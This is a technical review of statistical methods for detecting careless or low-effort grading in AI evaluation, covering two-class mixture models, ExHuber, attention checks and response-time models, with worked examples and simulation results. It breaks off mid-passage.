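# Detecting careless or low-effort grading in AI evaluation with latent-class models

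## What careless grading is and how a hidden class is inferred

Careless grading means giving scores, labels or votes without paying attention to what is being judged. Developers and researchers measure the quality of AI systems largely by having someone grade their outputs, and in a spreadsheet a grade given without reading the output looks like any other. Latent-class models, a kind of mixture model, are a statistical way to find such grades afterwards. They treat attentive and careless graders as two hidden groups and use the pattern of scores to estimate how likely each grader is to belong to the careless group. Psychologists developed many of these models for questionnaires that people answer about themselves, so results from those studies may not hold for people or models grading AI outputs.

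These graders include paid raters, professional translators, website visitors and language models. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 paid raters in five countries compared answers from a language model according to their own preferences. Professional translators mark errors in machine translations. Under the scoring scheme in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2024), a major error counts 5 points, most minor errors 1, a minor punctuation error 0.1, and a passage that is not a translation at all 25. The total has no fixed maximum. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) report about two million votes by October 2024. For *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), two language models labelled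 all 17,930 turns of conversation in a study of an AI "reflection agent", after the researchers had tested candidate models against human coders.

The grades may be category labels, ratings from 1 to 5, positions on a slider, open-ended sums like the translators', or votes between two answers.

Careless grades can distort a comparison between AI systems even when the sample is large. Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), who had crowd workers chat with AI systems and rate them from 0 to 100, note in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* that truly random errors cancel in an average over many ratings. Careless grades don't cancel this way, because they have their own average, which is unrelated to the output. Suppose two chatbots deserve 80 and 60, and a fifth of the graders give 90 to everything. The averages are then 82 and 66. Both are too high, the gap has shrunk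 from 20 points to 16, and more grades from the same pool will not restore it. Uniformly random scores from 0 to 100 would shrink the gap just as much, since they average 50 for both chatbots. If the careless graders happen to rate mostly one chatbot, the order can flip.

Careless grading can change rankings. When Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of the votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset with random ones, two of the three models they followed moved by five places. Careless grades can also make unrelated qualities look related, as when a grader gives every output the same score for fluency as for accuracy. The evidence on such false relationships comes from questionnaires and is mixed. Uglanova, Nagy and Ulitzsch (2026), in *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding*, cite one analysis in which about 14% careless respondents inflated correlations by about .07,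 and a simulation in which 5% were enough to reverse the sign of a correlation. They also cite work in which comparisons of country averages stayed the same after a correction for 6% careless respondents.

### What counts as careless

Welz and Alfons (2023), in *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore*, adopt a definition of careless responding as giving answers that are not based on the item's content. They prefer it to an older definition based on low motivation because carelessness can be unintentional. People paid to compare AI answers can also be careless without meaning to be. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) attributes low-quality preference labels to exhaustion and lack of expertise, without assuming bad intent.

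Exhaustion and lack of expertise are different problems, though. A tired grader who has stopped reading is careless, while one who reads the output and misjudges it has made an honest error. Some grading tasks produce many honest errors. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), human annotators marked the erroneous stretches of translated text, and their agreement with one another reached an F1 score of at most 0.51 (F1 measures overlap on a scale from 0 to 1). The paper attributes this to the difficulty of the task. Treating disagreement as a sign of inattention would mean dismissing a good part of that work.

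Severity is different from carelessness. A severe grader gives 40 where others give 60, but still scores the better output above the worse one. Ji and colleagues remove severity by subtracting each worker's average from that worker's scores and dividing the result by the worker's standard deviation. This standardisation does not remove carelessness. Random scores remain random, and a worker who gives 90 to everything has a standard deviation of zero, so the division is impossible.

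Sincere disagreement is the hardest to distinguish from carelessness, because both put a grader at odds with the majority. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) applied common filters to ratings of chatbot safety and to a survey of crowd workers. The filters often removed people who disagreed and kept those the datasets' creators had marked as spam.

Careless answers take several forms. Some people click at random. Others straightline, giving the same answer to every item. Between these extremes, some people favour one category, such as 4 on a five-point scale, whatever the item, but don't choose it every time. A straightliner who always picks the middle grade is harder to detect, because the middle is seldom far from anyone else's grade. Welz and Alfons also mention repeating sequences such as 1-2-3-4-5, and they stress that many careless respondents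 start out attentive and give up partway through.

Careless graders may be easier to detect by a lack of variation in their answers than by random clicking. In the chatbot-safety ratings, Fleisig and colleagues could not distinguish most of the marked raters from the genuine ones by their labels, but the minority who stood out gave answers that varied unusually little.

### Screening with a check or an index

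The oldest way to detect careless grading is to include items that an attentive rater should get right. One kind, the attention check, may be a direct instruction ("select this label") or a statement that no attentive person would endorse, such as "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns", which Welz and Alfons quote. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* used a version suited to paired comparison, in which raters saw a request for an essay for a school science project, with one answer that was an essay and others about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. A gold item, whose correct grade is known in advance, works similarly but is harder to recognize as a test.

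Ji and colleagues note that when the gold items are all high-quality conversations, a worker who gives high scores to everything passes, and in their experience many workers try this. A more recent problem is workers who hand the task to a language model. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), in which people labelled posts about well-being, forbade this, blocked known browser agents and flagged anyone who selected and copied the text. Grades from a language model do depend on the content, so a search for answers that ignore the content could easily miss them.

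Other tools need no planted items. The long-string index is the length of a person's longest run of identical answers. The even–odd index measures how well a person's answers to the even-numbered items of a scale agree with their answers to the odd-numbered ones. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a person's set of answers lies from the average set, adjusting for the usual correlations between items. A high score on one item and a low score on another therefore counts as unusual only if the two normally go together. Time cut-offs flag anyone who answers faster than a person could read, for example in under two seconds per item.

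Each of these indices misses some kinds of careless responding. Ulitzsch, Shin and Lüdtke (2023), in *Accounting for careless and insufficient effort responding in large-scale survey data*, point out that the long-string index misses random answers and diagonal patterns, while the even–odd index misses straightlining, because giving the same answer every time is perfectly consistent. Researchers therefore combine several indices, but each one adds another cutoff that somebody has to choose, such as how long a run is too long or how many failed checks are too many. The raters in *Whose Assessment of Distress?* saw three checks in every 30 posts and were excluded after two failures, though no statistical principle dictates a cutoff of two.

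Uglanova and colleagues know of no clear theoretical or statistical rule for setting such thresholds, and they report that small changes in them have repeatedly produced large changes in how many people are flagged. *CounterCount* (2026) gives an example from a test used to screen annotators for counting attributes in images. Requiring a perfect score would have rejected about a fifth of otherwise excellent annotators for a single error in eight trials. No threshold fully separates careless graders from attentive ones, because their grading patterns overlap. A long run of top marks, for example, can come from a straightliner or from an attentive grader who saw a run of excellent outputs.

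An evaluation can keep every grader and give the less reliable ones less weight. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Towards Efficient Machine Translation Evaluation by Modelling Annotators*, judged the standard quality filter for crowd workers who grade translations overly conservative and proposed a model that weights workers this way. A mixture model allows something similar for carelessness, because it gives each grader a probability of being careless.

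### Two hidden classes

A two-class mixture model starts from a story about where the data came from. A share π of the graders is careless and the rest are attentive. Attentive graders produce a set of grades x with probability f₁(x), which depends on the content of the outputs. Careless graders produce it with probability f₀(x), which does not. Since nobody observes the classes, the analyst sees only the blend:

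P(x) = π f₀(x) + (1 − π) f₁(x)

Bayes' rule then turns the question round, from how likely the grades are in each class to how likely each class is given the grades:

P(careless | x) = π f₀(x) / [π f₀(x) + (1 − π) f₁(x)]

This is the posterior class probability. It is high when the grades would be common among careless graders and rare among attentive ones, and it rises with π.

Suppose a grader marks 8 outputs as acceptable or unacceptable, and gets 4 right and 4 wrong when compared with the known correct marks. Suppose also that 10% of graders are careless and are right 50% of the time, while the rest are attentive and are right 90% of the time. The probability of this exact sequence of marks is 0.5⁸, or about 0.0039, if the grader is careless, and 0.9⁴ × 0.1⁴, or about 0.000066, if the grader is attentive. Multiplying these by the class shares of 10% and 90% gives 0.00039 and 0.000059.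 The first is 87% of their sum, so the probability that the grader is careless is 87%.

| Correct marks out of 8 | Share of attentive graders with this result | Share of careless graders with this result | Probability that the grader is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5% | 27% | 0.87 |
| 5 | 3% | 22% | 0.42 |
| 6 | 15% | 11% | 0.08 |

Each further correct mark divides the odds of carelessness by nine, so carelessness goes from probable to improbable within two marks. The middle row doesn't support a firm classification, which is useful to know. Uglanova and colleagues similarly note that an analyst can learn little from a posterior of .60, whereas .90 is a fairly clear indication.

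To classify each grader as careless or attentive, an analyst still has to choose a cutoff probability. In this example, a cutoff of 0.5 flags everyone with four or fewer correct marks. Analysts usually judge such a rule by its sensitivity, the share of careless graders it flags (64% here), and its specificity, the share of attentive graders it leaves unflagged (99.5%). Also flagging graders with five correct marks raises sensitivity to 86% and lowers specificity to 96%. In a pool of 1,000 graders, that catches about 21 or 22 more careless graders and wrongly flags about 30 more attentive ones. Both measures matter because a rule that flags nobody would classify about 90% of this pool correctly but miss every careless grader.

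This holds only if the two assumed accuracies describe the graders. A grader who reads every output closely but finds the task hard might be right only 60% of the time. That grader will get four or fewer right in about 41% of such tests, and the model will classify those results as careless because it has only two classes and a score that low fits the careless one better.

In practice the analyst usually does not know the 90%, the 50% or the 10% either. The analyst could calculate these figures from the graders' classes, but needs the same figures to infer the classes with Bayes' rule. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm gets around this by starting with a guess at the figures. The expectation step computes each grader's posterior probability of being careless as if the guess were correct. The maximization step then re-estimates the figures, counting each grader partly in both classes.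 For example, a grader with a posterior of 0.42 counts as 0.42 of a careless grader and 0.58 of an attentive one. The algorithm then repeats both steps with the new figures.

Suppose ten graders get 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 4 marks right, and we use the figures above as the starting guess. The graders' posterior probabilities of being careless add up to about 2.27, so the estimated share of careless graders rises from 10% to 23%. The estimated accuracy of the careless class rises from 50% to 54%, and that of the attentive class falls from 90% to 88%. On the next round, the probability that the grader with five correct marks is careless rises from 0.42 to 0.57, purely because of the other nine graders' results. No round makes the observed grades less probable under the model, and the algorithm stops when the estimates hardly change. Ten graders are far too few for a trustworthy result.

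The fitting procedure can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but worse than another further off. The usual precaution is to start from many different guesses. Uglanova and colleagues used 25 random starts and kept the solution that made the data most probable.

The method does not require gold items and can be used on personality questionnaires, which have no correct answers. There, the model identifies the careless class by answers that follow the same distribution on every item, apart from each person's preference for certain categories, whereas attentive answers vary with the item's content. A comparable grader would give scores that do not change between good and bad outputs. How well this separates the classes depends on the items, which Uglanova and colleagues examined by simulation. Even a clean separation does not prove that the second group was careless, because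 the algorithm finds two patterns of answers and the analyst labels them based on assumptions.

### How common careless answers are

The share π affects every verdict, so we need to know which values are realistic. Most published figures are for questionnaires. Uglanova and colleagues collect estimates of roughly 5–12% careless respondents in offline studies, 6–10% in large-scale educational assessments and 10–16% in online samples of students. The figures are higher on paid recruitment platforms, at 11–32% on Prolific, which supplies research participants, and 55–80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks.

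The choice among these figures can change whether a grader is judged careless. The grader with six correct marks out of eight had an 8% probability of being careless when 10% of the pool was careless. If 55% of the pool is careless, the low end for MTurk, that probability rises to 47%.

The MTurk range can't be taken as the share of careless graders in AI evaluation, because the tasks, pay and screening differ. Some studies of people who graded AI outputs report how many failed a quality check, which is not the same as how many were careless. The lowest of these rates come from raters who had more at stake or more supervision. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes 123 people who each judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations; the researchers set aside 19 of them, or 15%, as unreliable, partly because of how long they took. The data collection for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*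 paid between $28 and $90 an hour, included a training phase and lost more than 350 raters, around a tenth, to repeated failures of quality or performance checks.

Workers on open crowd platforms did worse. Ji and colleagues ran three rounds of chatbot rating on MTurk, with almost 250 workers in each, and rejected between 30% and 44% of them. Workers passed if they rated ordinary chatbots significantly higher than one the researchers had deliberately broken. Each task had only six conversations, so an attentive worker could fail by chance. *ConVAWG* (2026) excluded two of its 12 evaluators of synthetic dialogues from the analysis, but that count combines failed checks with unfinished work and is too small to support a rate.

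In *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), 124 Prolific workers marked errors in short hotel descriptions written by a language model, and only 24% passed the attention checks. The workers were native English speakers with good approval records, and they were offered a bonus for passing. The other 76% were not necessarily careless. Many workers marked too much, especially when the source text was long, and the researchers suspected that workers who could not quickly find a fact in the source marked it as an error. This behaviour reflects both low effort and the difficulty of the task. In an earlier set of judgments on the same kind of text, the check was one very prominent planted error, and 8 to 11 of every 30 judgments were dropped.

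There is no figure for the share of apathetic votes cast by visitors to Chatbot Arena. Zhao and colleagues found no study of how such users behave that could be used to estimate it, and they note that an apathetic vote often looks the same as a sincere vote between two answers that are hard to rank.

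## Five-point questionnaires and the conditions for telling the classes apart

Uglanova and colleagues have no correct answers to check against, so they separate questionnaire respondents by whether their answers depend on what the items say. Their model has a separate equation for each kind of answer.

### One equation for each class

For attentive respondents they use a graded response model, a standard model for answers in ordered categories. It gives the probability that person i's answer to item j lies above category k:

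P(xᵢⱼ > k | attentive) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(αⱼθᵢ + βⱼₖ)])

Here θᵢ is the person's position on the trait, such as extraversion, measured in standard deviations from the average. The discrimination αⱼ is how strongly the answer to item j depends on that trait. It is negative for a reversed item such as "I avoid parties", which extraverts tend to reject. A five-point item has four thresholds βⱼₖ, which describe how readily people go beyond each of the first four categories. If a questionnaire measures several traits, the model adds up their contributions.

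The equation for careless respondents has no trait in it:

P(xᵢⱼ > k | careless) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(ζᵢ + βₖ)])

The thresholds βₖ have no index j because they are the same for every item. The remaining term, ζᵢ, is the person's preference for high or low categories, and it acts equally on all items. The model estimates how much this preference varies between people.

On an item with a discrimination of 2 and thresholds of 2.5, 0.83, −0.83 and −2.5, an attentive person one standard deviation above the average has a 76% probability of answering 4 or 5 and a 6% probability of answering 1 or 2. On a reversed item with the same thresholds, these probabilities are swapped. A careless person's probabilities would be the same on both items.

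The second equation is meant to catch several kinds of carelessness at once. Vogelsmeier, Uglanova and colleagues (2024) explain how in *Investigating dynamics in attentive and inattentive responding together with their contextual correlates*, which applies the same model to short surveys people answer several times a day. If preferences hardly vary between people, ζᵢ is close to zero for everyone, and each answer is a fresh draw from the same set of probabilities, which is random clicking. If preferences vary widely and the thresholds lie far apart, each person keeps choosing one category, which is straightlining. Values in between produce people who favour a category without always choosing it. A pool that mixes random clickers and straightliners doesn't fit the equation properly, but the careless class can still capture both.

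The estimates for this class combine different kinds of carelessness, so an analyst can't tell from them how many people clicked at random and how many straightlined. Uglanova and colleagues point to other models with a separate class for each kind, but these require the analyst to list the kinds in advance. Their own model also treats each person as careless or attentive for the whole questionnaire, so it can't represent someone who gives up halfway.

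### When attentive people answer like straightliners

The two equations don't always predict different answers. Suppose 10% of respondents are straightliners who pick each category equally often, and the rest are attentive. All five items have the thresholds and the discrimination of the example above. Averaging over the attentive people's traits and applying Bayes' rule gives these probabilities that a person with five identical answers is careless:

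| Answers | All items worded the same way | Two of the five items reversed |
|---|---|---|
| All 5s, or all 1s | 0.47 | above 0.99 |
| All 4s, or all 2s | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| All 3s | 0.88 | 0.88 |

When all the items are worded in the same direction, a row of fives is about equally likely to come from a straightliner or from a very extraverted person who read every statement. Two reversed items are enough to tell them apart, because an attentive extravert won't agree both that she enjoys parties and that she avoids them. Reversed items don't help with a row of threes, because a moderately extraverted person can sincerely choose the middle answer for statements worded in either direction.

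Adding items helps tell the classes apart, but slowly if all the items are worded in the same direction. The probability for a row of fives rises from 0.47 with five items to 0.68 with ten and 0.85 with twenty.

Better items can make careless answers harder to detect, because attentive people answer them more uniformly. If the discrimination falls from 2 to 0.5, so that the items measure the trait poorly, attentive people hardly ever give five fives, and such a row almost certainly comes from a careless person. Reuning and Plutzer (2020), in *Valid vs. Invalid Straightlining*, reached a similar conclusion from a different model. They define valid straightlining as identical answers from someone who reads the questions carefully and answers truthfully. In their model, an attentive person's private answer to a question equals the trait multiplied by the question's validity, plus random error,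 and the person reports the category that contains this value. Identical answers are more likely when the errors are smaller and when the questions are equally valid. When all the questions are worded in the same direction, straightlining can therefore result from careful measurement as well as from low effort.

Items can also differ in how readily people agree with them, which Uglanova and colleagues call item heterogeneity. Agreeing with "I sometimes enjoy company" or "I am always the centre of attention" indicates extraversion, but an ordinary attentive person will agree with the first and reject the second. Somebody who gives both the same answer is more likely to be careless. Unlike reversal, item heterogeneity also helps identify people who always choose the middle option.

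### The simulation

Uglanova and colleagues tested these conditions on simulated answers, so they knew which respondents were careless. Each data set held 500 respondents and 5, 10 or 20 five-point items measuring a single trait. They chose one trait because several would give the model more information. In each data set, either none or 10% of the respondents were careless.

The careless respondents came in four versions. Straightliners drew one category at random and repeated it. Random clickers drew each answer separately, with all categories equally likely. Respondents in the third version followed the careless equation and favoured certain categories. The fourth version was half random clickers and half respondents with such preferences.

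The researchers also varied the items, reversing either none or 40% of them and setting the discrimination to 0.5 or 2. In the sets with low heterogeneity, an attentive person with an average trait would choose 4 or 5 on the easiest item 54% of the time and on the hardest item 14% of the time. In the sets with high heterogeneity, the figures were 73% and 5%. The researchers generated 200 data sets for each combination and fitted both the two-class model and a model in which everyone is attentive.

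They chose between the two models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which favours models that fit the data well with few parameters. When nobody was careless, the BIC favoured the attentive-only model in every condition, so the method did not falsely detect carelessness. *Mixture Item Response Models for Inattentive Responding Behavior* similarly reports no severe bias from fitting its older model to answers without inattention.

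When 10% were careless, the BIC reliably chose the two-class model under these conditions:

| Careless pattern | 5 items | 10 items | 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightlining | Always | Always | Always |
| Category preferences, alone or mixed with random clicking | Reversed items and high heterogeneity | Reversed items or high heterogeneity | All sets but one |
| Random clicking | High heterogeneity | Always | Always |

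The exception among the 20-item sets combined same-direction wording, low heterogeneity and strong discrimination, which is where attentive answers are most uniform.

It is easier to detect careless answers in a data set than to estimate how many people gave them. For random clicking and category preferences, the estimated share of careless respondents stayed between 9% and 11% on five-item scales with highly varied items, some of them reversed. With five similar items worded in the same direction, the estimate rose to nearly 14%.

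Straightlining produced the opposite error. The BIC always detected it, but the model underestimated how many people were doing it, with average estimates as low as 6% when the true share was 10%. The underestimate was worst for strongly discriminating items worded the same way, and it grew with the number of items, even though adding items is the usual remedy.

On longer scales, the model caught a larger share of individual straightliners but undercounted them by more overall. This can happen because the estimated share also includes attentive people whom the model misclassified as careless, who partly offset the straightliners it missed. Lengthening the scale may prevent more of these misclassifications than it adds correctly identified straightliners, though Uglanova and colleagues do not test this explanation.

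Specificity for individual respondents was above 0.90 in every condition, but many flags could still be wrong. At exactly 0.90, the model would wrongly flag 45 of the 450 attentive respondents in each data set. Even if it also caught all 50 careless respondents, nearly half of its flags would be wrong.

Sensitivity varied much more, and generally rose with the number of items, heterogeneity and reversed wording. For straightliners on scales worded in one direction, discrimination affected sensitivity more than heterogeneity did, and stronger discrimination slightly lowered it. An analyst seldom knows which kind of carelessness is present, so Uglanova and colleagues recommend at least ten items that differ clearly from one another, some of them reversed. If all the items are worded in the same direction, they recommend using at least 20 items with high heterogeneity to classify individuals.

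These results assume that the attentive equation is right, since the researchers used it to generate the attentive answers in every data set. Real questionnaires may measure more traits than the analyst expects. In their own simulations, Vogelsmeier and colleagues found that the method still worked when items reflected the trait more strongly on some occasions than on others, but not when the number or arrangement of the traits changed. The model may classify attentive answers as careless if the attentive equation cannot explain them.

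### Answers from four online platforms

A simulation can show that a model finds the careless people it was built to find, but not whether the second class in real data is careless. Uglanova and colleagues tested this by reanalysing answers that Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023) had collected for *Data quality in online human-subjects research*. The sample was 2,076 people on four online platforms (MTurk, Prolific, CloudResearch and Qualtrics). Each person answered ten items for each of the Big Five personality traits, and half of the items were reversed. By the simulation's standards, these were good conditions for telling the classes apart.

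The researchers ran the model separately on each of the five trait scales. It classified between 76.5% (extraversion) and 83.3% (openness) of people as attentive, and it tended to classify the same people as careless each time. It classified 62.4% as attentive on all five scales and 8.4% as careless on all five. If the five classifications had been unrelated, those shares would have been about 33% and 0.03%.

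Such consistency rules out chance, but carelessness is only one possible cause. Someone who reads every statement but regularly misunderstands the reversed ones would also look careless on all five scales.

The survey's five attention checks offer a comparison that doesn't depend on the pattern of answers. People had to recall a colour mentioned in the consent form, leave a text box blank, select "strongly agree" when told to, solve a simple sum, and avoid claiming a kind of colour-blindness that does not exist. People who passed more checks tended to receive higher probabilities of being attentive, but the correlations were weak, from .114 for agreeableness to .196 for openness. *A Mixture IRT Model for Handling Different Types of Careless Respondents*, an earlier version of the paper, describes the two methods as closely aligned, but correlations below .2 suggest otherwise.

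The checks may partly explain the weak correlation. Only 19.9% of people passed all five, while 70.9% failed exactly one, so at least one check probably tripped up many attentive people. Having so many people tied on the same score also limits how strongly it can correlate with other measures.

Comparing the platforms gave a clearer result. The share of people counted as attentive because they passed at least four checks ranged from 85.6% on MTurk to 96.9% on Prolific. The share the model classified as attentive ranged from 47.0% to 88.1% on extraversion and from 59.4% to 95.4% on openness. Platform predicted the model's classifications better than it predicted the check results, with an average Nagelkerke's pseudo-R² of 0.224 for the model and 0.071 for the checks.

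MTurk has a reputation for careless answers, so a good detector should find more of them there. Douglas and colleagues also found that participants on Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely than those on MTurk or Qualtrics to pass checks, follow instructions and work slowly enough to read the items. But the model's results could reflect some other difference between platforms, such as how easily people read English. Uglanova and colleagues accept that the stronger link doesn't establish which method measures carelessness better. They suggest experiments that change people's attention directly, for example by telling some of them to finish as fast as possible without reading. Another option is to add evidence from outside the answers. *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* (Ulitzsch, Pohl and colleagues, 2021) does this with response times.

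### Leaving the form of carelessness open

The two-class model has to say in advance what careless answers look like. The second equation is broad, but it can't represent someone who answers 1-2-3-4-5 over and over. Kim (2026), in *An Exact Marginal Likelihood for Inference under Careless Responding*, objects that the main form of carelessness in a survey is usually unknown, and that specifying it wrongly can bias the results. Kim's alternative, ExHuber, builds on a model that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964:

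P₀ = (1 − ε) Pθ + ε Q

P₀ is the distribution of answers in the whole population, and Pθ is the distribution among attentive people. Q is the distribution of all other answers, and ε is their share. The equation has the same form as the two-class mixture, except that Q can be any distribution. θ now stands for the parameters of the attentive population, such as its average, rather than one person's trait.

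A completely free Q over full sets of answers would be unmanageable, because ten five-point items allow almost ten million patterns. ExHuber therefore uses a summary of the answers, usually the total score after the analyst flips the reversed items. If each answer is scored from 0 to 4, ten items give 41 possible totals, so Q is a list of 41 probabilities.

The analyst wants θ and has no direct interest in Q or ε. Kim gives both of them prior distributions and averages over every value they could take:

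L(θ) = ∫∫ Πⱼ [(1 − ε) pⱼ(θ) + ε qⱼ]^Nⱼ · prior(Q) · prior(ε) dQ dε

Here Nⱼ is the number of people with total score j, and pⱼ(θ) and qⱼ are the probabilities of that score among attentive people and under Q. Multiplying out the brackets turns the integral into a sum over all the ways to divide the people at each score between the two sources. For each division, both integrals can be solved exactly. The number of divisions is enormous, but an algorithm that processes the scores one at a time takes about five milliseconds for 500 people and 41 scores.

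The prior on ε expresses how much carelessness the analyst expects, perhaps from similar surveys. The prior on Q expresses how many different scores the careless respondents are likely to give between them. Kim's usual prior on Q favours a few scores without specifying which.

### Why more data may not settle the answer

Freedom about Q has a price. For any proposed θ, one can ask how much contamination it would take to explain the data. The attentive part cannot supply more people at a score than the population contains, so the smallest possible share is

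ε_min(θ) = 1 − minⱼ [p₀ⱼ / pⱼ(θ)]

where p₀ⱼ is the proportion of the population with score j. If the prior treats every Q alike and the sample is large, the likelihood favours values of θ that need less contamination. The true value need not be one of them.

Suppose each person answers two yes-or-no items, and we record the number of times they say yes. Attentive people say yes to each item with probability θ, independently. The population turns out to have 20% with no yes, 40% with one and 40% with two. At least two accounts fit these figures exactly:

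| Number of yes answers | Population | If θ = 1/2 and 20% are careless | If θ = 2/3 and 10% are careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% attentive | 10% attentive, 10% careless |
| 1 | 40% | 40% attentive | 40% attentive |
| 2 | 40% | 20% attentive, 20% careless | 40% attentive |

Suppose one account has a fifth of the people saying yes to everything, and another has a tenth saying no to everything. Both accounts predict the same data, so θ is not identified, and adding respondents would not help to choose between them. Applying the rule of least contamination selects the second account and gives θ = 2/3, which is wrong if the true value is 1/2.

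Kim proves that the distribution needing the least contamination differs from the true attentive distribution by at most 2ε in total variation distance, where ε is the true contamination. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. Replacing a share ε of a distribution moves it by at most ε, so the true attentive distribution is within ε of the population. The distribution needing the least contamination is also within ε of the population, because it needs no more contamination than the true one. In the example, the limit is 0.40 and the actual distance is 0.19. With 30% contamination, the limit would be 0.60, which rules out little.

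The problem eases when there are many possible scores and careless people's scores fall on only a few of them. The remaining scores then show the shape of the attentive distribution, which a wrong θ can match at only a few points. Kim proves that under the prior favouring a few scores, the estimate converges on the true θ if enough scores are free of contamination. The number of uncontaminated scores must exceed twice the number that any rival θ would leave uncontaminated, by a margin that depends on the number of parameters. Two yes-or-no items give only three possible scores, so they can never meet this condition.

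Straightliners suit ExHuber for this reason. On ten items, they can only score 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 if none are reversed, and 16, 18, 20, 22 or 24 if four are.

### How ExHuber performed

Kim simulated 500 people answering ten items, with up to 40% of them careless, and compared how well several methods estimated the average score of the attentive people. When the careless people straightlined or repeated a sequence of answers, ExHuber stayed accurate at every level of carelessness. The two-class model's error grew as carelessness increased, which fits the undercounting of straightliners that Uglanova and colleagues found. Removing people with long runs of identical answers worked only for straightlining.

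The ranking changed when careless total scores were spread over the same range as attentive ones, as with random clicking or category preferences. Every method then made errors, but at 20% carelessness or more, the two-class model's errors were smaller than ExHuber's. The two-class model uses the separate answers, so it can detect that a person agreed with two opposite statements, which a total score doesn't show.

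A simpler simulation shows how much overlap between the classes matters. Attentive people endorsed each of 20 items with a probability of 30%, and careless people did so with a probability of either 75% or 45%. ExHuber's 95% intervals should contain the true value in about 95% of runs. When 20% of people were careless, the intervals contained it in 97% of runs if the careless probability was 75%, but in only 10% if it was 45%. No prior on the share of careless people fixed this.

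Kim then applied the methods to 394 people who had completed a different Big Five questionnaire online, with two attention checks. The 258 people who passed both checks served as the reference. Average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, came out as follows:

| Trait | Passed both checks | No correction | Two-class model | ExHuber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.477 | 0.496 | 0.482 | 0.498 |
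| Agreeableness | 0.688 | 0.652 | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.710 | 0.668 | 0.702 | 0.701 |
| Neuroticism | 0.457 | 0.468 | 0.457 | 0.475 |
| Openness | 0.629 | 0.607 | 0.616 | 0.614 |

ExHuber nearly matched the two-class model on conscientiousness, but on extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism it was slightly further from the reference than the uncorrected estimate. The two-class model was closest to the reference, or tied for closest to within 0.001, on every trait. People who pass two checks are an imperfect standard, but the only one available here.

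Kim attributes the weak results to overlapping scores. People who failed the checks clustered around the middle of each scale, where many attentive people also scored, and ExHuber picked up only the narrow peaks. ExHuber's estimates of ε ranged from 8% to 28%, while about a third of the people had failed at least one check. The estimate also includes any attentive answers that the assumed distribution fits badly, so Kim advises against reading it as the share of careless people.

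ExHuber estimates what the attentive population is like, but not who belongs to it. It treats two people with the same total score identically, even if one of them contradicted herself on every other item. The two-class model estimates each person's probability of being careless, which someone needs to decide whether to drop a grader, withhold a payment or ask for the work again.

### From questionnaire items to AI outputs

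Neither Uglanova and colleagues nor Kim studied people who grade AI outputs, so the following is an inference from their models. When a person rates a batch of chatbot answers from 1 to 5, the answers take the place of the questionnaire items, and the grader's severity takes the place of the trait. The quality of each answer determines how readily an attentive grader gives it a score above each category. A batch of answers of similar quality then works like a scale of similar items that are all worded in the same direction.

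A consistent, attentive grader may then give ten equally good translations the same score, as a straightliner would, so the most reliable graders would be the easiest to mistake for careless ones. With the figures used earlier, a row of five fives on similar items left the probability of carelessness at 0.47, and five top marks for five equally good outputs would be just as ambiguous.

Reuning and Plutzer report that in the 2006 wave of a large American survey of health and retirement, 1,198 people, or 16.4% of the sample, gave the same answer to all five questions about satisfaction with life. The questions were all worded in the same direction, and many people are satisfied with their lives, so some of these identical answers were probably sincere. Removing all of these people as careless would remove attentive people too, and Reuning and Plutzer's simulations show that this can substantially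 bias later analyses.

The most directly transferable remedy is to give each grader outputs of clearly different quality. Ji and colleagues did something similar by putting a deliberately broken chatbot among the ordinary ones. But their tasks had six conversations each, close to the length of the five-item scales on which the two-class model performed worst. Pooling a grader's scores over several tasks would provide a longer record, as long as the grader was equally careful throughout.

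Reversed items are harder to reproduce in AI evaluation, because most rating tasks ask only how good an output is. An evaluation could also ask how misleading the output is, and an attentive grader's two ratings should then move in opposite directions. When graders compare two answers, showing the same pair again with the sides swapped has a similar effect. An attentive grader with a clear preference would switch sides, while a grader who always picks the left answer would contradict himself.

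## Response times and carelessness in single answers

A grader who reads the first forty outputs in a batch and clicks through the last ten fits neither the attentive nor the careless class. Giving this grader a single label either discards forty usable grades or keeps ten worthless ones. Such lapses seem common in questionnaires. Vogelsmeier and colleagues followed 71 people who answered short questionnaires several times a day for two weeks. Their model classified 15 people as attentive every time, nobody as careless every time, and the other 56 as moving between the two states.

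Smaller pieces of work are harder to classify because each contains less evidence. A single 4 on a five-point scale doesn't show whether the person read the question. But computers can record how long each answer took, and people usually answer faster when they don't read the question. Ulitzsch and colleagues built their 2021 model on this difference.

### A hidden state for each screen

Online questionnaires often show several items on one screen. The 2021 model gives each person a separate hidden state, attentive or careless, for each screen, shared by all the answers on it, so a person can lapse on one screen and recover on the next. *An explanatory mixture IRT model for careless and insufficient effort responding* (2022) describes a related model that gives each answer its own state and does not use response times. On a Big Five data set, that model assigned higher probabilities of carelessness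 to later items.

In the response-time model, the probability that person i is attentive on screen s depends on the person and the screen:

P(attentive) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(ψᵢ − ιₛ)])

Here ψᵢ is the person's general attentiveness, and ιₛ is how hard it is to stay attentive on that screen. A screen near the end of a long survey might have a high ιₛ.

An attentive person's answers depend on a trait θᵢ, much as in the two-class model for questionnaires. The odds of choosing category k over the category just below it are

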